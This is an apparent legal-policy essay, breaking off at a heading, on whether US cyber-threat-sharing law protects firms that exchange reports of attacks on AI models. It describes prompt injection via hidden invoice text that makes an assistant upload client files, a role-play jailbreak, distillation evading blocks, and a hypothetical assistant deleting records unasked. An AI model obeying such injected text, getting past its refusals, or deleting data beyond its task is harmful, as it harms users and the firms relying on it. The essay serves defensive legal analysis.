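# Legal Risk and Liability Protection for Companies That Share Data on Attacks Against AI Models

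## What companies share about attacks on AI models, and what they risk by sharing

Companies that develop AI models or build products on them have to defend those models against people who try to manipulate or copy them. A company that discovers a new attack can warn others, which often helps because competing models work in similar ways and attackers tend to try several of them. But sending the warning carries legal risk. It may contain a customer's private data, antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and someone who later sues the company over the attack may obtain the warning and use it as evidence.

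In the United States, the main protection for such warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Congress wrote it with ordinary computer networks in mind, and it protects companies that share certain technical information about cyber threats. Short extensions have kept it in force. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the current extension lasts until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want renewal through 2035.

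People who work on AI security want companies to share more about attacks than they do now. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field should do next. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper also notes that publicly visible attacks are a fraction of the real activity, particularly against the most valuable systems. The panel was small, and some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services. The ranking is better evidence of what practitioners feel they lack than of how much harm better sharing would prevent.

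The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has explained why companies hold back. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing depends heavily on trust, and its value falls quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Uncertainty about what a company may lawfully share makes this worse. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June, the Forum's director asked for clear guidance on antitrust law, on export controls, and on when the public can obtain information that a company gives an agency voluntarily (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's members would gain from any new protection, and its brief on information sharing describes the fear of liability without citing a lawsuit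 over sharing.

### Three kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads to make the system follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it reads as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. An attacker who can put text in an email, a web page or a shared file can therefore try to give the model instructions, and a user who only asked for a summary may notice nothing. The damage depends on what the system can do. A chatbot may produce a misleading summary, but an assistant with access to a mailbox and a document store may send the documents to a stranger.

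A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons, and many add filters that check questions and answers. The attacker is the user, who may wrap the request in fiction, break it into harmless-looking pieces or put it in an unusual format. Because the user has an account and types into the box the developer provides, without breaking into the system, it is hard to say whether a computer security law covers the event at all.

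Distillation means querying a model at scale and training another model on its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when somebody does it to another company's model against that company's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese companies' distillation of American models extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes requests that travel through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, with software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. According to the agencies, the operators deliberately spread their activity so that nobody can detect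 it from a single point. This is a strong practical argument for sharing data, because each company sees only the activity that reaches its own systems.

Distillation can happen without a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who obtained a model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. They did this by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

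### What an attack report contains

An attack report is the information a company shares about an attack, such as the hostile input, the model's response, account details, the model version and the fix. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), provides a detailed template at the end of its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), in the form of a checklist under nine headings. CISA asks how the company first detected the attack, with times and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It asks for the model's name, version and architecture, the kinds of victim, the number of users affected and the severity of the harm. It also asks whether the company has fixed the problem and who the attacker is, if known, with a level of confidence. The technical data it requests includes the "adversarial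 prompt along with identified response content" that shows the attack succeeded. Sharing is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete reports.

Nearly every item that helps engineers also creates legal risk for the company that shares it. The prompt may contain a customer's own words, and the response may contain the files the attacker was after. The model's architecture is usually a trade secret. If the company ticks "severe" under harm, it creates a written record of its own assessment of the damage. It may also name the wrong attacker.

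A company can remove some details, such as subscribers' names, before sharing data on an attack, because recipients seldom need them to block a jailbreak. The prompt is harder to leave out, because other developers need it to test whether their own models are vulnerable to the same attack. Attackers could also use the prompt, however, and CISA directs companies to send unpublished demonstrations of a flaw through its separate vulnerability-reporting page.

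### Who could receive it

The simplest way to share attack data is to send it directly to a competitor. One security team can email another within the hour, without going through an agency or joining an organization. But unless the two companies have already agreed on terms, little limits what the recipient may do with the information. Direct communication between competitors also easily raises antitrust questions.

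Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories of information about the most advanced models: weaknesses, such as jailbreaks and adversarial inputs; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all tied to safety and security. For instance, a member may turn what it receives into synthetic training data, but only for safety-specific purposes such as closing a known gap.

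Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The legal set-up is meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies next, and in May it was still exploring what to share with governments. The Forum's own summaries report safety improvements at member firms, but not how many reports were exchanged or what any of them led to. They don't mention distillation by name, although a distillation campaign run through fraudulent accounts would seem to fit under unauthorised access. Meserole told Congress that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

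CISA receives AI reports through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. Companies outside the partnership can also submit reports. CISA may analyse and anonymise the information and pass it to industry, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and international partners. The sender can limit this with Traffic Light Protocol markings, which tell recipients how far they may distribute a document. The collaborative's playbook leaves out "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life or health, so it is poorly suited to reporting a jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison.

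DHS runs a separate automated feed for machine-readable data such as malicious web addresses. Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026) cites the department's inspector general, who counted 252 non-federal participants in 2020 and 87 in 2024. Even so, a company must normally use the department's own receiving process, the DHS channel, to be immune from suit for sharing data with the federal government.

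Meserole testified that many frontier developers already have voluntary one-to-one channels with the government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center is part of the Department of Commerce, not DHS, so a company cannot assume that a report sent there has the same protection as one sent through the DHS channel.

The administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC), which might suit attack reports but appears to remain only a plan. Firms in sectors such as banking already exchange threat information through such centres, but this would be the first built around a technology. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was moving between agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Meserole urged policymakers to build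 on existing channels before creating new ones.

The other project is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House (2026) launched in July under an executive order of June 2. The Treasury, DHS through CISA, and the Department of War worked on it with industry, and according to the White House it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes a CISA fact sheet of August 14 that narrowed the project to a layer that sorts reports, removes duplicates, and feeds an existing disclosure platform called VINCE. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that companies should keep reporting active incidents through other channels. Gold Eagle is meant for flaws that AI finds in software, not for attacks on AI models, though a flaw in the software around a model might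 qualify. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how the government would protect the confidentiality of submissions.

More organizations may begin receiving data on attacks. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an alliance linked to Nvidia had announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In October, President Trump announced a federal task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force did not include CISA. The group met on November 12 and discussed how infrastructure operators might disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences. The discussion produced no rule and no new protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI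 Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

### Three sample reports

Three hypothetical cases make the legal questions easier to test. All three involve the same fictional American developer, which sells a chat subscription to the public and a model service to businesses, and has customers in the United States and Europe. It takes part in the Forum's exchange, so it can choose among all the recipients now operating.

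The first report concerns a prompt injection. An accounting firm in Ohio uses the developer's assistant to sort email and search its documents. An attacker emails the firm an invoice that contains instructions in white text on a white background. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, collects 212 client tax files and uploads them to a web address the attacker controls. Some of those clients live in Germany. The firm alerts the developer four days later, and the developer takes nine more days to install a fix that makes the assistant ask before it sends files to an unfamiliar address. One of the developer's engineers had described this weakness in an internal memo two months earlier. The developer's contract with the firm promises to keep the firm's data confidential. The report contains the hidden text, the sender's address, the web address,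 the model version, the fix, and a log of the assistant's actions in which clients' names appear as file names. It also draws on an analysis of the cause that the developer's lawyers commissioned.

In the second, a subscriber in Texas, who pays monthly under his own name, uses a long role-play over several evenings to get the model to explain how to make a toxic gas. He has not stolen a password or accessed anyone else's data. Earlier in the same conversation, he wrote about his divorce and his medication. The developer cannot tell whether he is curious or dangerous. It closes his account and finds that the same input also works on a competitor's public model. Its report contains the conversation, the model's answer with the chemistry removed, the subscriber's email address, the model version and a description of the retraining that now makes the model refuse.

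The third is a distillation campaign. Over six weeks, 3,000 accounts send five million questions, mostly about programming and step-by-step reasoning. Many of the accounts share payment cards, and when the developer blocks one group, the traffic moves to another reseller within minutes. The developer's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its models' answers. The developer concludes with moderate confidence that a particular foreign AI company is responsible. One of the resellers also serves several hundred ordinary customers. The report contains account identifiers, payment data, IP addresses, sample questions, the suspected company's name and the detection method, which the developer treats as a trade secret. An employee has drafted a covering note proposing that every recipient refuse to serve either the suspected company or the reseller.

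### Liability, and the words for protection from it

The accounting firm might sue the developer for passing its clients' names to a competitor, and also over the loss of the files. The first claim rests on liability for sharing, which is legal responsibility for passing information on. The second rests on liability for the failure, which is legal responsibility for the security weakness or harm that the report describes. A statute can remove the first kind of liability and leave the second intact. The report may even help the firm prove its second claim, since it shows when the attack happened and how the developer could have prevented it. Mary Alexander Myers of the law firm Jones Day told Global Finance that companies should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share.

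The balance of risks is different in the other two cases. In the distillation campaign, the developer is the main victim, so few people have a claim over the failure. But the suspected company and the reseller have reason to object to the sharing. In the jailbreak case, the subscriber may complain that the developer disclosed his conversation. If somebody later used the gas, an injured person might sue over the model's answer.

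People often use "protection" to refer to several different legal devices. Under an immunity from suit, the court dismisses a claim early, without deciding whether the conduct would otherwise have been unlawful. An exemption takes conduct or a document outside one law but not others. If a report is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records, a journalist cannot use that law to get it from CISA, but the accounting firm can still demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit.

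A privilege is a right to withhold certain communications from the other side in litigation, such as those between lawyer and client. Showing such a communication to an outsider usually forfeits the privilege, which is a concern for the prompt-injection report because it draws on the lawyers' analysis. A confidentiality rule bars the recipient from passing the report on, but courts can often override the rule, and it gives the developer no defence to a claim about the stolen files.

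A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met. The term is also used for AI companies' promises not to sue outside researchers who probe their models. The term alone reveals little about what a company gets for meeting the conditions. The 2015 Act provides several protections. CISA lists non-waiver of privilege, protection of proprietary information, exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a bar on use in regulatory enforcement. It describes liability protection separately, for information that goes through the DHS process. All of these protections depend on what the company shares, because the Act covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Cyber threat indicators are information needed to describe or identify a threat or weakness. Defensive measures are techniques or tools that detect, prevent or mitigate one. CISA's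 position is that information about AI qualifies to the extent that it fits either definition.

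## Whether an attack on a model counts as a "cyber threat indicator"

The 2015 Act's definitions determine what it protects. In December 2022, Congress moved the main ones from section 102 of the Act to a common list of cybersecurity terms, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), which does not include the term "artificial intelligence". A lawyer checking an attack report has to work through several linked terms. An indicator describes a threat or a vulnerability, and a vulnerability is a weakness that could help somebody defeat a "security control".

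### Models, filters and refusal training

Under federal law, almost any distinct set of resources for collecting, processing or sharing information is an "information system." A model running on a developer's servers, together with its filters, accounts and logs, easily meets this definition. The Act also protects information stored on a system, so it rarely matters whether the model itself is considered only a very large file of numbers.

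The term "security control" is harder to apply. It covers "management, operational, and technical controls", but only those that protect against an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information, so whether a safeguard qualifies depends on its purpose. Training an assistant to ignore instructions in emails protects the customer's files, which makes it a technical control in the same way as a password check. The definition does not require a control to be conventional code or to work every time.

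Training a model to refuse to explain how to make a toxic gas protects people who might breathe the gas, but it does not protect the confidentiality of anyone's data. Engineers may call both this training and training that protects files safeguards, and one jailbreak may defeat both, but only the training that protects files is clearly a security control. Whether a filter on users' inputs is clearly a security control depends on whether it looks for malicious code or for questions about nerve agents.

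A developer can argue for a broader reading, because the 2015 Act does not define confidentiality or integrity. Section 3552 of title 44, part of federal information security law, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including for proprietary information. The developer could argue that refusal training restricts disclosure of dangerous knowledge held in its model, and that a jailbreak defeats this restriction. Engineers also often say that a system has integrity when it does its intended job free from manipulation, and a jailbroken model does not meet that definition.

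Both arguments have weaknesses. The chemistry usually comes from public text, so the developer has no secret to protect. Section 3552 defines integrity more narrowly than engineers do, as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and a jailbreak doesn't change the model. A court would probably look at that section first, since the 2015 Act takes its definition of "information system" from the same chapter. The broader reading is possible, but a company that relied on it would risk a court rejecting it.

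Once a safeguard counts as a security control, most weaknesses in it count as security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a control. A model's inability to separate its user's instructions from an attacker's text is such an attribute. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), by DHS and the Department of Justice (DOJ), adds that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, need not have an adverse impact on a system or its information.

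### Threats, vulnerabilities and indicators

A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. Congress excluded actions protected by the First Amendment and any action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service or consumer licensing agreement.

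These exclusions apply only to threats, and several types of cyber threat indicator do not depend on a threat. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following, or a combination of them:

| What the information describes | Does it depend on a cybersecurity threat? | Example from an attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Yes | Accounts that probe an assistant to learn which hidden instructions it obeys |
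| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | No | Hidden text that makes an assistant send files to a stranger |
| A security vulnerability | No | An assistant's readiness to send files without asking |
| A method of getting a legitimate user to enable the attack unwittingly | No | An invoice that takes effect when an employee asks for a summary |
| Malicious command and control | No, but it requires unauthorised remote access or use | A web page that feeds new instructions to a hijacked assistant |
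| Actual or potential harm from an incident | No, but it requires an "incident" | The kinds of files the attacker took |
| Any other attribute of a threat | Yes, and only if no other law prohibits disclosure | The suspected attacker's name |

A company must also share for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or a vulnerability. Because a vulnerability is enough, the company can report a way of defeating a security control without proving that anyone who used it was a threat. The two exclusions are therefore irrelevant to most prompt injections. This reasoning helps less with the toxic-gas jailbreak, because the developer still has to show that refusal training is a security control and that the purpose of sharing is to protect a computer system.

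The word "necessary" limits how much a company can include. DHS and DOJ consider the whole hard drive of a compromised computer unlikely to qualify, and apply the same limit to bulk network logs. A company can share the relevant parts, along with background that makes an attack recognisable, such as examples of a user's normal behaviour beside the abnormal behaviour. For an AI developer, that suggests sending the part of a conversation that contains the attack, with enough of the surrounding text to reproduce it.

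A defensive measure must be "applied to an information system" or to the information in it, but the threat or vulnerability it addresses can be one that is only suspected. DHS and DOJ give the example of an algorithm that searches stored network traffic for anomalous patterns, which is close to what a developer does when it looks for distillation. New training data or a filter rule could also qualify if it addresses a threat or vulnerability. Congress excluded measures that substantially harm someone else's system, or the information on it, without consent. Blocking a distiller is well within the definition, but feeding it corrupted answers to ruin the copied model might not be.

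### Paying users who break the rules

The Texas subscriber agreed to terms that forbid asking for weapons instructions, then asked for them. If he did nothing else, the terms-of-service exclusion applies and his conduct is not a cybersecurity threat.

There is a good case that he did nothing beyond breaking the developer's terms. He used his own account in the ordinary way and received text, which is what he pays for. He did not slow down the service or change the model. Apart from those terms, it is hard to name a computer security rule that he broke. DHS and DOJ, citing a Senate committee report, say that the definition excludes authorised activities with incidental adverse effects, such as heavy use of bandwidth.

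The developer would stress the word "solely". DHS and DOJ note that many terms of service forbid conduct that is also a cybersecurity threat, so breaking the terms does not by itself exclude an action from the definition. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, for example, also breaks the terms. Unlike a customer who lies about his age, the subscriber spent several evenings getting past a barrier he had every reason to know about. His subscription authorised him to use the model, but not to disable its safeguards.

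The developer's argument probably shows that the user did more than violate the terms of service. But a threat also requires a possible effort to harm a system or its information, and a model's answer to a chemistry question harms neither, unless a court accepts the broader reading of confidentiality or integrity. The developer might therefore win the argument about "solely" and still fail to show that there was a threat.

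The result would change if the subscriber had used the same role-play to obtain working ransomware. His action might then lead to an attack on somebody's computers, and the definition does not require the target to be the system he typed into. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a real case. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into performing 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Information on how the group manipulated the model fits the Act much better than a report about toxic gas does, even though the gas might kill people, because Congress wrote the Act to protect computers and the information on them.

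The exclusion covers only "consumer" agreements, and the Act does not define "consumer". Other federal statutes generally use the word for an individual who buys something for personal, family or household purposes. Under that definition, the subscriber's contract is a consumer agreement, but the contract under which a company builds a product on the developer's model is not. Business and developer terms are therefore probably outside the exclusion. A business customer could argue that it accepted standard terms online without negotiating, just as consumers do, and that Congress wanted to keep ordinary contract disputes out of cybersecurity law. But Congress applied "consumer" to both kinds of agreement, and the word would be redundant if it covered every customer.

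Some campaigns mix the two. A distiller may open thousands of personal subscriptions for a commercial purpose, and so break consumer terms even though no consumer is involved. Evidence of false names, shared payment cards and evasion of blocks would then help the developer show that the distiller did more than break those terms. But conduct can fall outside the exclusion without being a threat, as when a business customer breaks its contract by paying late.

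### Prompts as protected speech

The First Amendment exclusion does not cover every attack on a language model, even though prompts consist of words. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to protect speech that was an integral part of a crime. The white text in the accounting firm's invoice was written to steal files, and its author has no better claim to free speech than someone who types in a stolen password.

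The role-play is a closer case. Writing fiction with a chatbot, asking how poisons work and testing a model out of curiosity all look like expression or inquiry that the government could not easily punish. The First Amendment restrains the government, so the developer can still close the account. But the developer cannot call the subscriber's action a cybersecurity threat if the Constitution protects it. The protection would be weaker if he intended to use the gas on somebody. Before relying on that definition, the developer's lawyers would have to decide whether the Constitution protects the role-play without knowing what he intended.

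The First Amendment question is easier when the attacker is foreign. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a foreign AI company that directs a distillation campaign from its own country could not use the exclusion. An American reseller might try to use it.

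### The three sample reports

Most of the prompt-injection report qualifies. The hidden text is a method of exploiting a vulnerability, and it gets an employee with legitimate access to set off the theft unwittingly. DHS and DOJ say that a phishing email's sender address, malicious links, attachments and content typically meet the definition of an indicator. The invoice resembles a phishing email, but it deceives the assistant instead of the employee. The model version helps identify the vulnerability, and the fix is a defensive measure.

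The developer can say that the attacker took 212 tax files without naming the clients in the log. Similarly, in one of the guidance's examples, an engineering company that has suffered an intrusion describes the types of files that appear to be missing. The developer could name the accounting firm if the recipient could use the name to protect somebody's systems, but a competing developer seldom needs it to fix its own assistant. DHS and DOJ also warn that sharing a victim's name to help sell a rival product is not a cybersecurity purpose. The lawyers' technical account of the cause may qualify as a cyber threat indicator, but their views on who was at fault don't describe a threat or a vulnerability.

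It is doubtful that the Act covers the main part of the jailbreak report, because coverage depends on whether refusal training is a security control. It is also doubtful that the retraining that fixed the problem counts as a defensive measure, because such a measure has to address a threat or a vulnerability. The subscriber's remarks about his divorce and medication fall outside the Act on any reading. His email address is unlikely to qualify either, because other developers can test the role-play without knowing who wrote it.

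The developer could improve its position with further testing. If the same role-play also makes an assistant ignore its limits on opening customers' files, or produces working malware, the developer has found a way to defeat a safeguard that clearly protects computer systems. It could then report the technique for that reason and leave out the chemistry. This would work only if the tests showed such a result and the developer shared it to protect systems.

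Whether distillation counts as a cyber threat indicator is doubtful for other reasons. A developer can argue that its model's behaviour is proprietary information, that confidentiality includes restrictions on access to such information, and that the operators used false accounts to get around those restrictions. The argument is strongest when the operators obtain something the developer hides from every customer, such as the model's internal reasoning in the campaign against OpenAI.

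In the sample campaign, however, the accounts received ordinary answers to five million questions. The developer sells such answers, and the system kept working for everyone else. The harm is that a competitor may build a cheaper rival, which looks more like a commercial injury than a security failure. A suspected distiller would also compare itself to the heavy user of bandwidth in the Senate report.

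The parts of the distillation report most likely to count as indicators are therefore the account identifiers, IP addresses and traffic patterns that show how the operators got around the developer's blocks. A sample of the questions could qualify as context, but sharing all five million would conflict with the limit on bulk data. The suspected company's name falls under the catch-all for other attributes of a threat, so the developer would first have to check that no other law prohibits disclosing it. Naming the reseller has some support, because DHS and DOJ would let an incident-response firm identify a small business whose compromised equipment attackers are using, as necessary to describe the attack. The employee's proposal that every recipient refuse to serve the reseller is neither an indicator nor a technique applied to a computer system.

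### Harder cases

**Extraction of hidden instructions.** Businesses that build on a model usually give it instructions that users do not see, and may tell it to keep them secret. A user who tricks the model into repeating them has obtained information that its owner meant to restrict. This fits "confidentiality" better than the chemistry answer does, particularly if the instructions contain trade secrets or a password. The Act does not set a minimum strength for a control, though the user could argue that telling a model to keep its instructions secret is too weak to count as one. If the business publishes the instructions, they are not confidential.

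A report of a jailbreak can qualify even if the jailbreak is already online. Congress limited "critical infrastructure information" to information "not customarily in the public domain", but put no such condition on cyber threat indicators, which the U.S. Code defines in the same list of terms. In its checklist for AI incidents, CISA expressly asks for publicly known demonstrations of a flaw, including those on social media. A company still has to separate the method from the person who posted it. The jailbreak may be a method of defeating a security control, but publishing it is probably protected speech, so the researcher who did so may not be a threat.

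**A company's own finding.** Developers employ red teams to attack the company's own systems and find weaknesses. Their findings can qualify as cyber threat indicators even without an outside attacker, because a vulnerability is enough. DHS and DOJ give the example of a software publisher that shares a flaw in its own software. If a red team gets an assistant to leak files, the developer can share that finding under the Act. If it gets the model to explain how to make toxic gas, the finding raises the same doubt as the Texas report. If its tests show only that a model knows a lot about dangerous viruses, and no safeguard was defeated, there is no vulnerability to report. This limit matters to members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement extends to dangerous capabilities.

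**Misbehaviour with no attacker.** Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to tidy a folder and, without being manipulated, it deletes the company's records. The deletion is awkward to describe as an "unauthorized effort" to harm the company's information. But the Act defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", and does not mention an attacker. The company could argue that the deletion was an incident and that a description of the harm is an indicator.

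DHS and DOJ guidance on industrial equipment gives this argument some support. Under that guidance, a company could share data from a control system that fails early if it suspects that someone exploited a vulnerability. A sharing centre could also circulate an irregular response pattern that several companies have seen in the same controller, if the pattern appears to reflect a vulnerability. Data on a model that behaves strangely for unknown reasons might qualify in the same way. The developer's case weakens once it learns that the cause was an ordinary training error. The Act does not cover a model that invents a court case or gives a biased answer with no effect on anybody's system or data.

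### The official position

CISA is right that AI information qualifies to the extent that it meets the definitions, but that leaves open which information meets them. The agency's request for adversarial prompts suggests that it expects some of them to qualify, though it may also welcome prompts that the Act does not protect. Its playbook excludes AI safety topics from the process it describes, but that exclusion does not change the statute. A jailbreak that endangers life could still be an indicator if it also defeats a security control.

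For details, the playbook refers companies to the joint guidance from DHS and DOJ. The April 2024 edition draws its examples from phishing, malware, ransomware and industrial control systems, and states that it does not have the force of law. According to CNAS, DHS updated the guidance in November 2025 without mentioning AI. If so, the update does not explain how CISA's sentence from January applies to a model.

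CNAS accepts that the existing text may cover some AI-related sharing, but it wants Congress to explicitly add signs of distillation, including unusual query patterns, API abuse, and coordinated extraction.

A bill introduced in September 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would clarify the text by stating that security vulnerabilities can include those affecting AI. It would also add "compromise" to "defeat" in several places, which would help cover attacks that weaken a safeguard without disabling it. The House Committee on Homeland Security approved the bill unanimously, according to DHInsights (2025), but Congress has since extended the old text without these changes.

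Lawyers could cite the bill to argue that AI was already covered, because its sponsors introduced the AI language with the word "including", or that it was not, because they thought the language worth adding. Courts usually give little weight to bills that did not pass. The bill would not change the definition of a security control, so it would do more to cover prompt injection than the toxic-gas jailbreak. The Schiff–Banks bill of July 2026, formally the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, uses broader definitions.

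### What a company's lawyers can approve

A lawyer can be confident that a prompt injection that steals data, a red-team finding of the same kind, and a jailbreak that produces a working cyberattack all count as cyber threat indicators, provided the report leaves out unnecessary details. Dangerous capabilities, false answers and proposals to boycott a customer clearly do not count. It is uncertain whether jailbreaks that produce other dangerous content and most distillation count, and these are two of the subjects AI developers most want to exchange information about.

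Uncertainty about the definitions is itself a problem, because a company's lawyer has to decide whether the data qualifies before the company shares it, while a judge would decide only after somebody sued. If the lawyer makes a single mistake about the definitions, the company could lose all the Act's protections, including immunity from suit. DHS and DOJ stress that sharing outside the Act is not in itself unlawful, but the company would have to rely on whatever other law allows. If it is wrong about that law, it pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit of the warning goes to its competitors.

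*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises organizations that are unsure whether the Act covers their participation in such programmes to consult lawyers and look for other protection, such as contract terms. This is sensible but takes time. CNAS argues that uncertainty about AI discourages sharing, though it gives no example of a company withholding a report, and one of its three authors runs an organization for sharing threat intelligence. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. In the sample cases, a cautious lawyer might approve sharing the text hidden in the invoice within the hour but hold back the role-play for review, even though the role-play still works on a competitor's public model.

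## Protection from lawsuits under the 2015 Act

Two provisions of the 2015 Act can protect a company that shares an attack report containing cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. Section 104(c) makes the sharing lawful, and section 106(b) requires a court to dismiss a lawsuit over it. A company usually gets both protections or neither. If it sends the information to the wrong federal agency, however, the sharing is lawful but the company isn't immune from suit.

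### Permission to share and immunity from suit

Section 104(c), codified as section 1503(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lets a company share an indicator or a defensive measure for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company can share it with the federal government or any other "non-Federal entity", which includes companies, non-profits, and state and local governments. A developer may therefore disclose part of a customer's conversation if that part is an indicator, even when a privacy statute forbids the disclosure. DHS and DOJ read the "notwithstanding" phrase as overriding conflicting criminal and civil laws. Section 108(k) also displaces state laws that restrict or expressly regulate what the Act authorises, such as a state data-privacy law.

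Under section 106(b), as codified in the U.S. Code, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for sharing or receiving this information in accordance with the Act, and a judge must promptly dismiss any such case. This applies whatever the plaintiff's legal theory. If the report met the Act's conditions, the provision would bar both a defamation suit by the suspected distiller and a suit by the reseller for interference with its business. It also protects the engineer who sent the report, because the definition of a private entity includes officers, employees and agents.

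A company that has permission to share data but no immunity still has a defence. If a client of the accounting firm sued the developer for sending log data to the FBI, the developer could reply that section 104(c) overrides the privacy law the client relied on. DHS and DOJ added a note making this point to the 2024 edition of their guidance. But without immunity, the developer has no rule that would end the case regardless of the claim, so it would have to show that each claim conflicts with the permission. That is harder when the claim rests on a general duty, such as negligence, than when it rests on a statute that forbids disclosure.

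Before dismissing a lawsuit against a developer that has immunity, the judge has to decide whether the information was an indicator, and perhaps what the developer knew about the personal data in it. If the parties dispute those facts, the developer could spend months in litigation before it wins.

### Conditions for immunity

To be immune, the sharer has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It is a private entity. State and local governments qualify only when they provide utility services such as electricity or water.
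2. The information is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.
3. It shares for a cybersecurity purpose.
4. Before sharing an indicator, it removes personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat, or uses a tool configured to do so.
5. It uses a security control to protect the information against unauthorised access.
6. It obeys any lawful restriction that whoever supplied the information placed on it.
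7. It protects classified information.
8. If the recipient is the federal government, it uses the DHS channel or fits one of two exceptions.

A large developer can easily meet most of these conditions, but an engineer who pastes an attacker's text into an open group chat could violate the fifth. Section 106 has no exception for honest mistakes. A developer that reasonably but wrongly believed a jailbreak was an indicator is no more immune than one that never considered the question, although the company's knowledge does matter for personal data.

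It makes sense to divide a report if the Act may not cover all of it, because DHS and DOJ treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing that must meet the conditions on its own. The developer could send the invoice's hidden text, the attacker's web address and the fix in one message, and send anything less clearly covered in another under a confidentiality agreement. If a court later found that the second message fell outside the Act, the first would have a good chance of keeping its protection.

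It is harder to tell whether the Act overrides contracts. The developer promised the accounting firm that it would keep the firm's data confidential, and a contract is not obviously a "provision of law" that section 104(c) overrides. Section 108(g) also suggests that the promise still binds the developer, since it bars any reading of the Act that would "amend, repeal, or supersede" a contract or terms of service. But section 106(b) bars every cause of action for protected sharing, and breach of contract is a cause of action.

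The developer could reconcile the two by saying that the contract remains in force, so the firm may cancel it but cannot sue for damages over the sharing. The firm would answer that a promise nobody can enforce in court has in effect been superseded. I doubt a company would want to test this.

 

The firm can also base an argument on the sixth condition, because it alerted the developer and may have supplied the invoice. If the confidentiality clause counts as a lawful restriction on that information, a developer that passes the invoice to a competitor is not sharing "in accordance with" the Act and loses its immunity. A developer can avoid the dispute by writing an exception for security reports into its customer contracts or by asking the firm for consent.

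### What the immunity leaves out

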